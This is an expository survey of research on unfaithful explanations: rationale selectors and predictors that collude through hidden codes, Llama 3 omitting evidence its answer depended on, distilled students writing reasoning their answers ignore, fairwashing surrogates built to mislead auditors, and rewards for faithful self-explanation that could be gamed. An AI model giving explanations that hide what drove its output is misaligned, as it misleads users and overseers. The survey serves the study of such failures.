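To get these good results, the researchers first had to make the task easier. Ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a predictor can do fairly well on palate using text about smell. To reduce this effect, they trained on smaller sets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverged more. They left out taste because its ratings were still too closely correlated with the overall score.

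The measure is also generous. Any word from the right sentence counts, so a comma earns as much credit as "gorgeous".

### Colour words as a possible code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports a test of Lei and colleagues' method on passages that discuss only appearance. The selector was penalized for showing more than a fifth of the words or more than three separate pieces. One positive review described a dark beer whose large tan head slowly sank and left thick lacing, the traces of foam on the glass. The selector showed "dark-brown/black color" and left out the praise for the foam.

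Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the two networks could use some colours to mean "positive" and others to mean "negative". The paper presents this as a clue to encoding rather than proof, since a colour can also indicate whether the reviewer liked the beer. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the whole review. With the complement predictor added, the selector chose "huge tan" and "thick lacing" instead, and accuracy rose to 80.4%. Under the original measure, the colour words would have been just as correct as these descriptions of the foam.

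A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers had a separate classifier read the full review and pass its answer to the selector, which chose 10% of the words. Prediction accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, almost matching the 87.6% from full reviews. But the explanations got worse, as the share of selected words from the right sentences fell from 86.1% to 68.4%.

On the appearance-only reviews, the same kind of selector left out nearly all the informative words. Its predictor was 87.0% accurate, and another classifier was 85.8% accurate using only the unselected words. Adding the complement predictor to the training lowered accuracy on the unselected words to 73.6%.

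Two people also guessed the sentiment of reviews after the researchers had masked the selected words. If the explanations had contained all the evidence, the guesses would have been right about half the time. They were right 63.5% of the time with the original method and 58.0% with the remedy, a modest improvement.

### What an independent evaluator exposed

Jethani and colleagues train their independent evaluator, EVAL-X, to predict an input's label when each feature is hidden with 50% probability. They then give it the features a selector has chosen and measure how often it predicts the correct label.

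On handwritten digits, a model that saw whole images was 97.8% accurate. The explanation methods had these results:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X showed a single pixel per image. Its 11.4% under EVAL-X is about what always answering "1" would get, because 1 is the most common digit in the test images. INVASE showed much the same pixels for every digit. BASE-X sometimes marked a 1 or a 7 by showing very few pixels or none.

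BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains its selector and predictor jointly but keeps the same optimisation technique and penalty. The 30-point gap between the two methods under EVAL-X is therefore good evidence that joint training causes the problem.

The L2X result needs more caution. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within five points of the full model's. That rule favours codes, since a code needs few pixels. L2X might have behaved better if allowed 50 pixels. REAL-X's high score is also somewhat circular, because its predictor trains on random selections, as EVAL-X does.

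Tests on artificial data avoid this circularity because the researchers know which features matter. In three datasets, one feature decided which of the others determined the answer. REAL-X selected this branching feature every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. On the first dataset, INVASE's own predictor was 71.3% accurate and REAL-X's was 70.1%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the worse explanation. However, 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant features, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

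### The radiologists' rankings

The same researchers then predicted cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from chest X-rays. They used 5,600 images, about half from patients with the condition, and had each method select square patches. Doctors diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, so a useful explanation should show the edges of both.

L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, little better than a coin toss. INVASE and BASE-X also dropped to about 52%. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether each selection showed enough to diagnose the condition. They saw the selections in random order and could rank them as tied. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

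The radiologists' rankings are a better test of REAL-X than the digit scores, because they don't depend on any network's training. But the radiologists judged whether a doctor could use the patches, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Their rankings can't show that the selector chose the heart's outline for the reason a doctor would.

### REAL-X can encode too

Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X on images made of two colour patches and two patches with pictures of a cat or dog. The colour in the upper patch determined which of the two animals set the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it showed the animal that set the label, and not the colour, for every image in the dataset. The reader would see a dog and the answer "dog", but wouldn't learn why the other animal didn't count.

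No single patch could have contained both pieces of information, so the limit was partly to blame. But people often impose such limits to keep explanations simple, and training the predictor separately didn't prevent encoding once the limit was in place.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, object that REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible selection of features, and the number of selections doubles with each added feature. They return to joint training and change what happens to hidden features.

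Their example is a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales on days below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales on warmer days. Temperature always matters, but if zeros replace hidden values, the selector can hide the temperature on all warm days, and the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". Hide&Seek instead replaces hidden values with random draws from the data. A hidden 27°C might become 12°C and mislead the predictor, so the selector has to show the real temperature.

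This makes encoding harder but doesn't rule it out. A predictor could still notice that 12°C is an odd match for high iced tea sales and infer that the temperature is fake. Drawing replacements that fit the visible features would prevent this, but it requires a good model of how all the features vary together. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage with the simpler random draws, even when features were highly correlated. They also proved a lower bound on how often jointly trained pairs using fixed replacements misidentify important features, and the rates they measured were often close to that bound.

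### Interlocking

Encoding is a flaw in the solution that best satisfies the training objective. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how training can get stuck before it reaches that solution.

Suppose each review has two sentences, and the first is the better guide to the rating. If the selector happens to start by showing only the second, the predictor learns to use that one. If the selector then shows the first sentence, the predictor does badly because it hasn't been trained on it. Training therefore pushes the selector back to the second sentence, and the predictor is trained even more on the less useful sentence.

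The paper illustrates this with a small table of losses, where lower is better:

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But once the two networks reach the bottom-right corner, with a loss of 2, neither can improve by changing alone.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. If it shows sentence 1 with probability p, the loss is 2 + 8p with the predictor trained on sentence 2, and 20 − 19p with the one trained on sentence 1. The second loss is smaller only when p exceeds two-thirds, so the loss would have to rise from 2 to about 7.3 before it could fall to 1. Ordinary training avoids steps that increase the loss.

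The paper proves that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss changes in a straight line as the selection probabilities change. The best predictor's loss at each point is the lowest of these lines, which produces an arch. The low points of an arch are at its ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and the starting point can determine which end training reaches.

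To test this, the researchers trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. Then they trained it together with a selector that could show it any one sentence. The task was to predict the aroma or palate rating, but first sentences are usually about appearance, and people had marked them as relevant in at most 0.5% of the test reviews.

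They scored the selections by F1, which combines the share of the selection that people had also marked with the share of people's markings that the selector found. With ordinary training, F1 was 65.9 for aroma and 51.0 for palate, and accuracy was about 84% for both.

| Rating to predict | Passes on first sentences | First sentence selected | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 14.5% | 61.5 | 82.6% |
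| Aroma | 20 | 80.5% | 11.0 | 76.8% |
| Palate | 10 | 63.9% | 5.5 | 77.3% |
| Palate | 20 | 100% | 0.6 | 75.6% |

In the last row, the bad start left the model selecting the wrong sentence for every review. All the training ratings were correct, so training on true labels did not prevent this error. Accuracy fell by only eight points, presumably because people who like how a beer looks also tend to like how it feels in the mouth.

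A second experiment used a planted clue instead of a bad start. The researchers added a comma or a full stop to the beginning of each review, so that the mark matched the rating in 70%, 75% or 80% of cases. At 80%, the selector chose the first sentence in 99.9% of aroma reviews and 100% of palate reviews. Accuracy here stayed within two points of normal, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the failure.

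Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that sees all the sentences, weighted by the selector's probabilities. The selector learns from this second predictor, so it gets some feedback about sentences it rarely selects. With the 80% clue, A2R selected the first sentence in about 30% of reviews. But in the palate test, after 20 training passes on first sentences, it selected the first sentence 97% of the time.

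A milder version of the problem occurs without any interference. When the standard method was trained on ordinary palate reviews, it chose sentences about aroma in more than 20% of cases during the first six training passes. Its final F1 was seven points below A2R's.

### Correlations that selection creates

Interlocking in these tests came from a bad start or from a clue in the data. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that a selector can create a false clue from clean data.

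Suppose every review contains a full stop, so its presence gives no information about sentiment. If the selector happens to select it in 90 of 100 positive reviews and 10 of 100 negative ones, then 90% of the predictor's inputs that contain a full stop come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat it as a sign of positive sentiment, which rewards the selector for selecting it in even more positive reviews. In a real example that Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, the entire explanation for a positive beer review was ".".

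To measure how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections, they trained a selector without any reward for accuracy, so that it picked an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, which suggests the fragments contained little sentiment.

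The gap probably overstates the problem. The full-text predictor wasn't trained on fragments, so it may have missed some real evidence. The other predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had memorised much of its training data. But the selector gets its feedback from training reviews, and on those reviews the predictor rewarded meaningless selections.

Liu and colleagues also trained a second selector, the attacker, to find words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. It succeeded very often against the standard method, though some of those successes may have used real evidence, since a negative review can contain some praise. The remedy trains the predictor to give every class equal probability when given the attacker's words. This reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%.

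On hotel reviews about service, this remedy raised F1 from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, so the large improvement in the explanations did not show up in accuracy. The text experiments all used one random seed, but F1 rose in every comparison with the standard method, across six datasets.

Two other papers try to break such codes. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a rival selector to imitate one class's explanations using reviews from the other class. Punctuation can't work as a code because the rival can find it in those reviews too. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) randomly replaces unimportant words in the explanation during training, so the predictor can't depend on them. This improved F1 by up to 21% relative to their baseline.

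### Synonyms that change the explanation

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) doubt that showing the predictor's input explains much. As in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the review about Iran, the selector may already have made the decision, and it is as much a black box as the model people wanted to understand.

They tested whether people could at least predict what a selector would do. They took sentences from film reviews and replaced one word with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters checked 100 replacements and found that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the old explanation would still have been adequate for all 91.

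When researchers replaced a word and the model's prediction stayed the same, the explanation still changed in 22.6% of cases with Lei and colleagues' training method and 33.5% with a newer, more accurate one. With the newer method, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples of a model's selections. For each of 20 more sentence pairs, they had to say which selection belonged to the original and which to the altered version. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40.

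The study is small, and instability doesn't prove encoding, since a harmless selector might switch between two equally good phrases in a review. But the result undercuts the claim that these models are interpretable by design, because even trained readers couldn't predict how the selector would respond to a trivial edit.

### Explanations written by language models

Puli and colleagues looked for the same problem in Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They wrote short reviews in the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model to identify the sentiment about the movie and list all the words it had relied on.

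The model listed only "hollow" with the first ending and only "resplendent" with the second. On more than 70% of the reviews, it gave the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, while an explanation that doesn't encode should score at least −0.69 in this test.

Nobody had trained Llama 3 together with a predictor that could learn a code, so this isn't the collusion seen with L2X. A person asked the same question might also say "hollow" and think the rest too obvious to mention. But the instructions called for a complete list, so the omission still misleads a reader who assumes the list is complete. The test covers one fairly old model and an artificial kind of review, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

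*READER* (2026) reports a related measurement on a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives written reasons for its verdict. The researchers trained an outside classifier to guess the verdict from the reasons alone, after removing the words "AI" and "human". It guessed 99.9% of the system's correct verdicts and 97.8% of its incorrect ones.

The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the reasons are informative. But it also means that when the system mistakes a student's own essay for AI writing, its reasons point to "AI" almost as clearly as when it is right. A teacher would have to check the reasons against the essay to find the mistake. The test also can't show whether the classifier relied on the content of the reasons or on quirks of wording that a teacher would never notice.

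### What overlap with human highlights measures

Most of these experiments had correct labels, and many had passages highlighted by people, so researchers could see selections get worse even when accuracy barely changed. If they had measured only accuracy, they would have missed the planted comma and the poor hotel explanations.

The highlights vary in quality, however. Storek and colleagues report that BeerAdvocate had its reviews withdrawn from research use, though Liu and colleagues still used them in 2025. Storek and colleagues used film reviews instead, but the annotators were inconsistent, marking a few short phrases in one review and several whole sentences in another. A selector can lose points just for choosing more or fewer words than the annotators did. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reduces this problem by including a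 score computed on exactly as many selected words as the annotators marked. It separately measures whether the selected words are enough to predict the correct label.

Even perfect human highlights record what a person considers good evidence, which may not be what the model used. In the worst interlocking run, the selector's highlights had almost no overlap with the human ones, but the first sentence, which it highlighted, was exactly what the predictor had read. A reader who saw a remark about colour given as the reason for a palate rating could tell that something was wrong. If the selector had been trained to match the human highlights, it could have shown a convincing sentence about palate while still choosing it because of the comma at the start of the review. The F1 score would have been excellent, and only an experimenter who knew about the comma or thought to remove it could have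 discovered what the system relied on.

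## Experiments with distilled copies of a model

A rule list that copies a black box is a series of if-then rules tried in order, with a default prediction for records that match none of them. Anyone can read the whole list and apply it to a record by hand. But many different rule lists copy the same black box about equally well, and whoever presents the explanation can choose among them.

To make such a surrogate, an engineer fits a rule list, a small tree or a linear model to the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes, much as Craven and Shavlik made their decision trees.

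A surrogate with 95% fidelity on 1,000 records classifies 50 of them differently from the black box, but the score doesn't identify which 50. There are about 10^85 ways to pick 50 records from 1,000. Short rule lists can produce only a tiny fraction of these patterns, but still a great many. Researchers use the term Rashomon set for all the models of a given type that fit almost as well as the best one.

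### Picking the fairest copy

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this choice. They imagine a company that faces complaints about biased decisions and answers with a surrogate that looks fairer than the model it uses. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that make this quantity small:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

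Disagreement is one minus fidelity. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women, get a particular prediction. K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the weights. When β is zero, the search is an ordinary attempt to copy the black box with few rules.

They tested it on US census records, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, and on Florida criminal records, where the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The black boxes were random forests, which combine many decision trees. For each dataset, they tried 12 combinations of β and λ and generated 50 rule lists per combination. Then they discarded every list with more than half the black box's unfairness and kept the remaining list with the highest fidelity.

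On the census records, the chosen rule list had 90.8% fidelity and cut the gap between men and women from 13 percentage points to about 6. FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by influence, put sex second for the black box and last for the rule list. On the criminal records, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, so an auditor who asked for the fidelity score should have rejected that explanation.

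The algorithm can also explain the decision about a single person. The rule list then has to match the black box's decision about her and look fair among the people most similar to her. Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list with no gap for each of 2,634 women with a low-income prediction. Such a list is easy to find, because a rule that gives everyone in the group the same unfavourable prediction meets both conditions.

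### The trade-off on four datasets

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) mapped the trade-off more thoroughly in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. For each of 300 limits on unfairness, they found the surrogate with the best fidelity that stayed within the limit. They used four kinds of black box, four definitions of unfairness, and three kinds of surrogate: rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a probability.

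The table gives the results for logistic surrogates that were less than half as unfair as their black boxes. The gaps are the differences between groups in how often the black boxes gave the positive prediction.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Black boxes' gap | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
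| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit card default | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

The credit card result is weak evidence of danger, since halving a gap of two or three points hides very little. Fidelity was lowest for COMPAS, where the bias was largest. The census result is the most worrying, because a substantial gap shrank by half and the surrogate still looked like a good copy. Surrogates built with the fairness limit were generally only slightly less faithful to the model than those built without it.

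The company built its surrogate for one group of complainants, but the surrogates did about as well on people outside that group, so an auditor probably couldn't catch the trick by testing them on fresh records. One surrogate built to explain a neural network had 95% fidelity to it, and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other black boxes. If the same rules match four different models this closely, high fidelity can't show that they describe how any one of them works.

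### Where the disagreements fall

A surrogate that rarely disagrees with a model can still hide a large bias if its disagreements all favor the group the model disadvantages. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of 500 men and 30% of 500 women. A surrogate copies every decision except that it approves 50 of the women the model refused. Its fidelity is 95%, but it approves 40% of the women, which halves the gap between men and women.

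If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are women, the surrogate needs to change only ten decisions to reduce the gap between men and women by ten percentage points, and fidelity is 99%. The minimum loss of fidelity is the reduction in the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the records. Bias is therefore easiest to hide when it affects a small minority, because average fidelity stays high.

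By this arithmetic, disagreeing with the random forest on fewer than 4 records in 100 would have been enough to produce the reduction on the census records in the 2019 experiment. The rule list disagreed on about 9 in 100, presumably because a few rules usually can't reproduce a random forest exactly.

A woman who was refused might discover the problem by applying the surrogate to her own file, because it would predict approval. An auditor could look for the same problem by measuring fidelity separately for refused women. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that low fidelity in particular subgroups might reveal fairwashing, though they didn't test this. Comparing the black box's own approval rates for men and women would be simpler still, and requires its decisions but no explanation. Fairwashing works best on an auditor who sees only the surrogate and its average fidelity score.

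An engineer who isn't trying to hide the bias may still leave it out by picking the simplest rule list with 95% fidelity.

### How closely students copy their teachers

The surrogates above were much simpler than the models they copied. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* tested in 2021 whether a student could match a teacher with the same architecture. A small student network for handwritten digits, trained on several hundred thousand images, agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test cases. For a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%.

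The students didn't fully match their teachers, even on the images used for distillation. In one experiment, agreement on those images reached only 83.3% after 5,000 passes through the data. It rose to nearly 100% when the researchers started the student's weights more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's. Ordinary training had therefore failed to find a near-perfect copy even though one was possible.

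The experiments also measured how well a student agreed with a teacher it had never learned from. This agreement was often almost as high as that between the teacher and its own student. Two accurate models agree on many cases because both are right, so an agreement score needs this comparison before it counts as evidence of copying.

Disagreeing with its teacher can raise or lower a student model's accuracy. If the teacher is right on 90 of 100 cases and the student disagrees with it on 10 chosen at random, about 9 of those disagreements replace a right answer with a wrong one. Disagreement helps only if something steers it disproportionately toward the teacher's mistakes.

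True labels can produce a more accurate student than a teacher's outputs if there are enough of them. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained identical students on either true labels or a teacher's outputs. With 75,750 photographs of food, students reached 81.8% accuracy from labels and 75.1% from the teacher, which was itself 70.8% accurate. With only 1,020 photographs of flowers, students were more accurate when trained on the teacher's outputs (41.4%) than on labels (35.8%). That teacher was 86.6% accurate, so most of the student's disagreements with it were errors the teacher had not made.

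The student model distilled for food images also outperformed its teacher, although it was trained without any true labels. One likely reason is that the teacher was originally trained on other images and had only its last layer retrained for food, while all of the student's layers were trainable.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also found, across several small datasets, that students whose agreement with the teacher rose most tended to gain most in accuracy. The 2021 work found that closer agreement could reduce accuracy, but there the teacher and student had the same architecture and mostly the same data, so the student had little extra to learn from the teacher. When the teacher was instead a more accurate group of three networks, closer agreement went with higher accuracy.

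For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* found negative correlations between students' agreement with their teacher and their accuracy on two of six arithmetic tests. Similarity between the student's written reasoning and the teacher's also predicted the student's accuracy poorly. These correlations pool students of different sizes, so they don't show that differing from the teacher made any particular student more accurate.

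For an explanation, it matters most which of the teacher's answers the student copies. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models to find out. They compared each student with two controls: a network trained independently of the teacher, and a student whose "teacher" gave every class equal probability. The second control was often the most accurate, which suggests that some of distillation's benefit does not come from what the teacher learned.

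Students often copied the teacher only slightly. When they copied it substantially, their agreement with the teacher usually rose more on its wrong answers than on its right ones, and this gap grew as training relied more on the teacher. A ceiling effect explains part of the gap. If an independent network already matches 95% of the teacher's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, distillation can raise agreement by at most 5 percentage points on the right answers and 60 on the wrong ones. The result still matters for anyone worried about locking in errors, because students have the most left to copy from the teacher's mistakes.

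### Reasons that don't support the answer

Developers also distil written reasoning. A large language model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and a smaller model learns to produce both. This training makes the smaller model match the large model's words, including those that don't help justify the answer.

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 rationales from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They judged that 42% added nothing to what was already in the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. In one of their examples, the question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. A teacher model that had the correct answer, "no", gave the reason that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit.

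Training a student on examples whose rationales don't help in finding the answer encourages it to get the answer directly from the question and write the rationale separately. The student then gives irrelevant reasons, as its teacher does, but its answers may still be accurate.

SCOTT changes both sides of the process. On the teacher's side, it uses contrastive decoding. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, and SCOTT scores each candidate t as

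log P(t | correct answer) + log [ P(t | correct answer) / P(t | altered answer) ]

where the altered answer is either blank or wrong. The first term favours fluent text. The second favours words that become more likely when the teacher has the correct answer, so "the back is a part of the body", which fits either answer, loses out. For the strawberries, the new rationale was that the spine supports the body, so someone with back pain couldn't pick them.

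SCOTT also adds counterfactual training for the student. The teacher writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that answer when it receives the rationale. A keyword distinguishes these examples from ordinary questions. Since the same question now has different target answers depending on the rationale, the student can't get the answer from the question alone.

Wang and colleagues tested this on four sets of common-sense and factual questions, using a 20-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. Three people judged whether rationales supported the answers. The share of supporting rationales rose from 48% with ordinary decoding to 63% with contrastive decoding against a wrong answer, though agreement between the judges was only fair.

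SCOTT used a simulatability test on the students, in which another network had to predict each student's answers with the help of its rationales. Rationales from SCOTT's students improved these predictions more than those from ordinary distilled students, while accuracy on the tasks stayed about the same. However, many of the rationales end by restating the answer, so the network could use that last sentence and ignore the reasons before it.

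Editing the rationales gives better evidence of whether a student's answers depend on them. When the researchers replaced half the words in a rationale at random, a student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy, so its answers mostly didn't depend on its rationales. SCOTT's students lost more accuracy, and also gained more when the researchers gave them better rationales. Larger students were more accurate, but their answers depended less on their rationales.

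SCOTT makes the answer follow from the rationale, but the rationale can still be false, and a student that learns to follow its rationales faithfully will follow the bad ones too. In one example that human raters preferred to the ordinary version, the teacher explained why a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure. It gave the recommended daily sodium intake as 2,400 mg and the sodium in the pickles as 0.5 g, which is only about a fifth of the daily amount and suggests the opposite.

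### Wrong reasoning with right answers

The usual safeguard is to discard examples in which the teacher's answer is wrong. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* that a rationale can contain errors and still reach the correct answer. Their method, CoPeD, also teaches the student to repair faulty rationales and gives less weight to examples whose rationale and answer seem to fit together badly.

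Two language models judged the results. Rationales supported the true answer in 59.3% of cases after ordinary distillation and 70.2% with CoPeD, compared with 73.2% for the teacher. One of the judges was ChatGPT, which was also the teacher, so it may have favoured students that wrote like it. In the same paper, SCOTT did badly on accuracy. With one student model, it averaged 31.6%, against 44.3% for ordinary distillation. The tasks were different from those SCOTT was originally tested on, but the gap casts doubt on the idea that its gains come without a loss of accuracy.

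*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) deliberately trained students on wrong reasoning. It collected solutions to 3,000 maths problems and sorted them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. Students trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and made 94.7% of the improvement. A student's high score is therefore poor evidence that its training solutions were right. The content of the solutions may still matter, because an incorrect solution may contain many sound steps before it goes wrong.

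*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a harsher test with small models and artificial school maths problems whose steps a program can check. The researchers swapped the reasoning between unrelated problems and trained models on the mismatched examples. These models still answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds correctly, but they never wrote a valid solution. The paper notes that the models could have done useful reasoning internally, which this check can't detect. But their written steps didn't show a reader why the answer was correct.

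The effect varies by task. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), students did best with incorrect reasoning on one set of questions, with correct reasoning on another, and with no reasoning on a third. On one of these sets, the answer and the reasoning were both correct in only 2.5% of cases.

Good reasoning from the teacher doesn't guarantee a better student either. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) compared students' scores before and after distillation, a check that earlier studies had left out. On five maths benchmarks, training on solutions with correct answers made most students worse. They had probably already learned much of this material. Distillation usually helped on tasks chosen because the teachers were far ahead of the students.

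The clearest measurements of how distillation affects the reasoning itself come from medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on solutions to medical exam questions written by a much larger DeepSeek model. They then had a third model judge each reasoning step separately and told it to ignore style and confidence.

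| | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Wrong steps, judged by a language model | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Wrong steps, judged by a clinician (150 steps) | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The student's answers improved while its reasoning got worse, and it made far more errors than the teacher. SCOTT was designed to address flaws that pass from teacher to student, but most of these errors did not come from the teacher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student had learned to write like an expert but lacked the knowledge to get each claim right. A model can choose the right option from a short list even when details of its explanation are wrong.

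The language models used as judges gave quite different error rates, but all of them found more errors after distillation, as did the clinician. Larger students also made more errors after distillation, though the increase was smaller. But Mistral-7B, a weaker model, started with many more errors and made fewer after training.

Discarding wrong answers wouldn't have solved the problem. On questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who trained the next model on only these questions would be using explanations in which more than a third of the judged steps were wrong.

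## Training runs in which a model learns to explain its own behaviour

A model trained on another model's solutions can learn to write reasoning that its answers don't depend on. A counterfactual test can catch this. The experimenter changes one thing in the input, sees whether the output changes, and checks whether the explanation accounts for the result.

The low-income rule in the loan example has 95% fidelity but fails this test. The model's prediction switches when the engineer changes the number of open accounts, which the rule gives no reason to expect. If the engineer raises the borrower's income instead, the rule predicts a switch, but the model's output stays the same. An explanation can match the outputs by relying on anything correlated with them, but it has to identify something they depend on to match how they change.

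In 2025 and 2026, several groups turned such tests into training goals for language models. The resulting rewards apply to a model's explanations, unlike majority-vote rewards, which apply to its answers. Usually, neither kind of reward depends on the correct answer to the question.

### Rewarding a mention only when it mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a story about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why Jordan stays, a model answers "to be helpful". When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the answer becomes "to take credit". Nothing else in the question has changed, so the added word caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

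Let I be 1 if the insertion changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

An explanation loses the reward if it leaves out an insertion that mattered or mentions one that didn't. Some earlier tests covered only insertions that mattered, so an explanation could pass by repeating every word of the question.

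During training, the model writes 16 explanations for each altered question, and the algorithm makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The model is given the altered question and its answer to that question, but not its answer to the original. Its explanations can earn the reward reliably only if they reflect what it would have answered without the insertion.

Cheah and colleagues measured the results with Phi-CCT, the correlation between I and M across a dataset. They balanced their data so that half the insertions changed the starting model's answer. With this balance, if the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the correlation is twice the share of correct cases, minus one. A score of 0.66 then means that explanations are right about the insertion 83% of the time, and a score of 0 is no better than chance.

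Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were trained on questions about everyday social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the insertions in these questions were random adjectives or adverbs. Others were hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", which always pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training on the same kind of insertion.

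| Insertion | Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Familiar tasks | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.058 → 0.607 |
| Hint | Held-out tasks | 0.012 → 0.246 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Random word | Familiar tasks | 0.048 → 0.536 | 0.210 → 0.404 |
| Random word | Held-out tasks | −0.073 → 0.070 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

The gains on familiar tasks are large. The best result on held-out tasks, 0.691, comes from one model and one kind of insertion, hints, which followed the same short list of templates as in training. When the insertions were random words, the trained models did little better than chance on held-out tasks.

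Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The largest gain on familiar tasks was Llama's, from 0.048 to 0.178. The paper's text attributes this gain to training on random words and testing on hints, and suggests that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosing whatever changed its answer. But the paper's results table lists the gain under training on hints and testing on random words. For the direction the text describes, the table shows a rise from 0.038 to 0.057, which is no real evidence of such a rule.

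The researchers also trained separate models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On random words, Qwen3-8B's correlation rose from 0.239 to 0.552. But when these models wrote ordinary explanations, without being asked about insertions, they still failed to mention the ones that had changed their answers.

### What counts as a mention

Balancing the data removes the simplest ways to game the reward, since always mentioning the insertion and never mentioning it both score zero. Cheah and colleagues also checked for two subtler ways, shortening explanations and copying from the question. Explanations became shorter after training, especially when they omitted the insertion, which the researchers interpret as a cautious strategy. Copying did not increase significantly.

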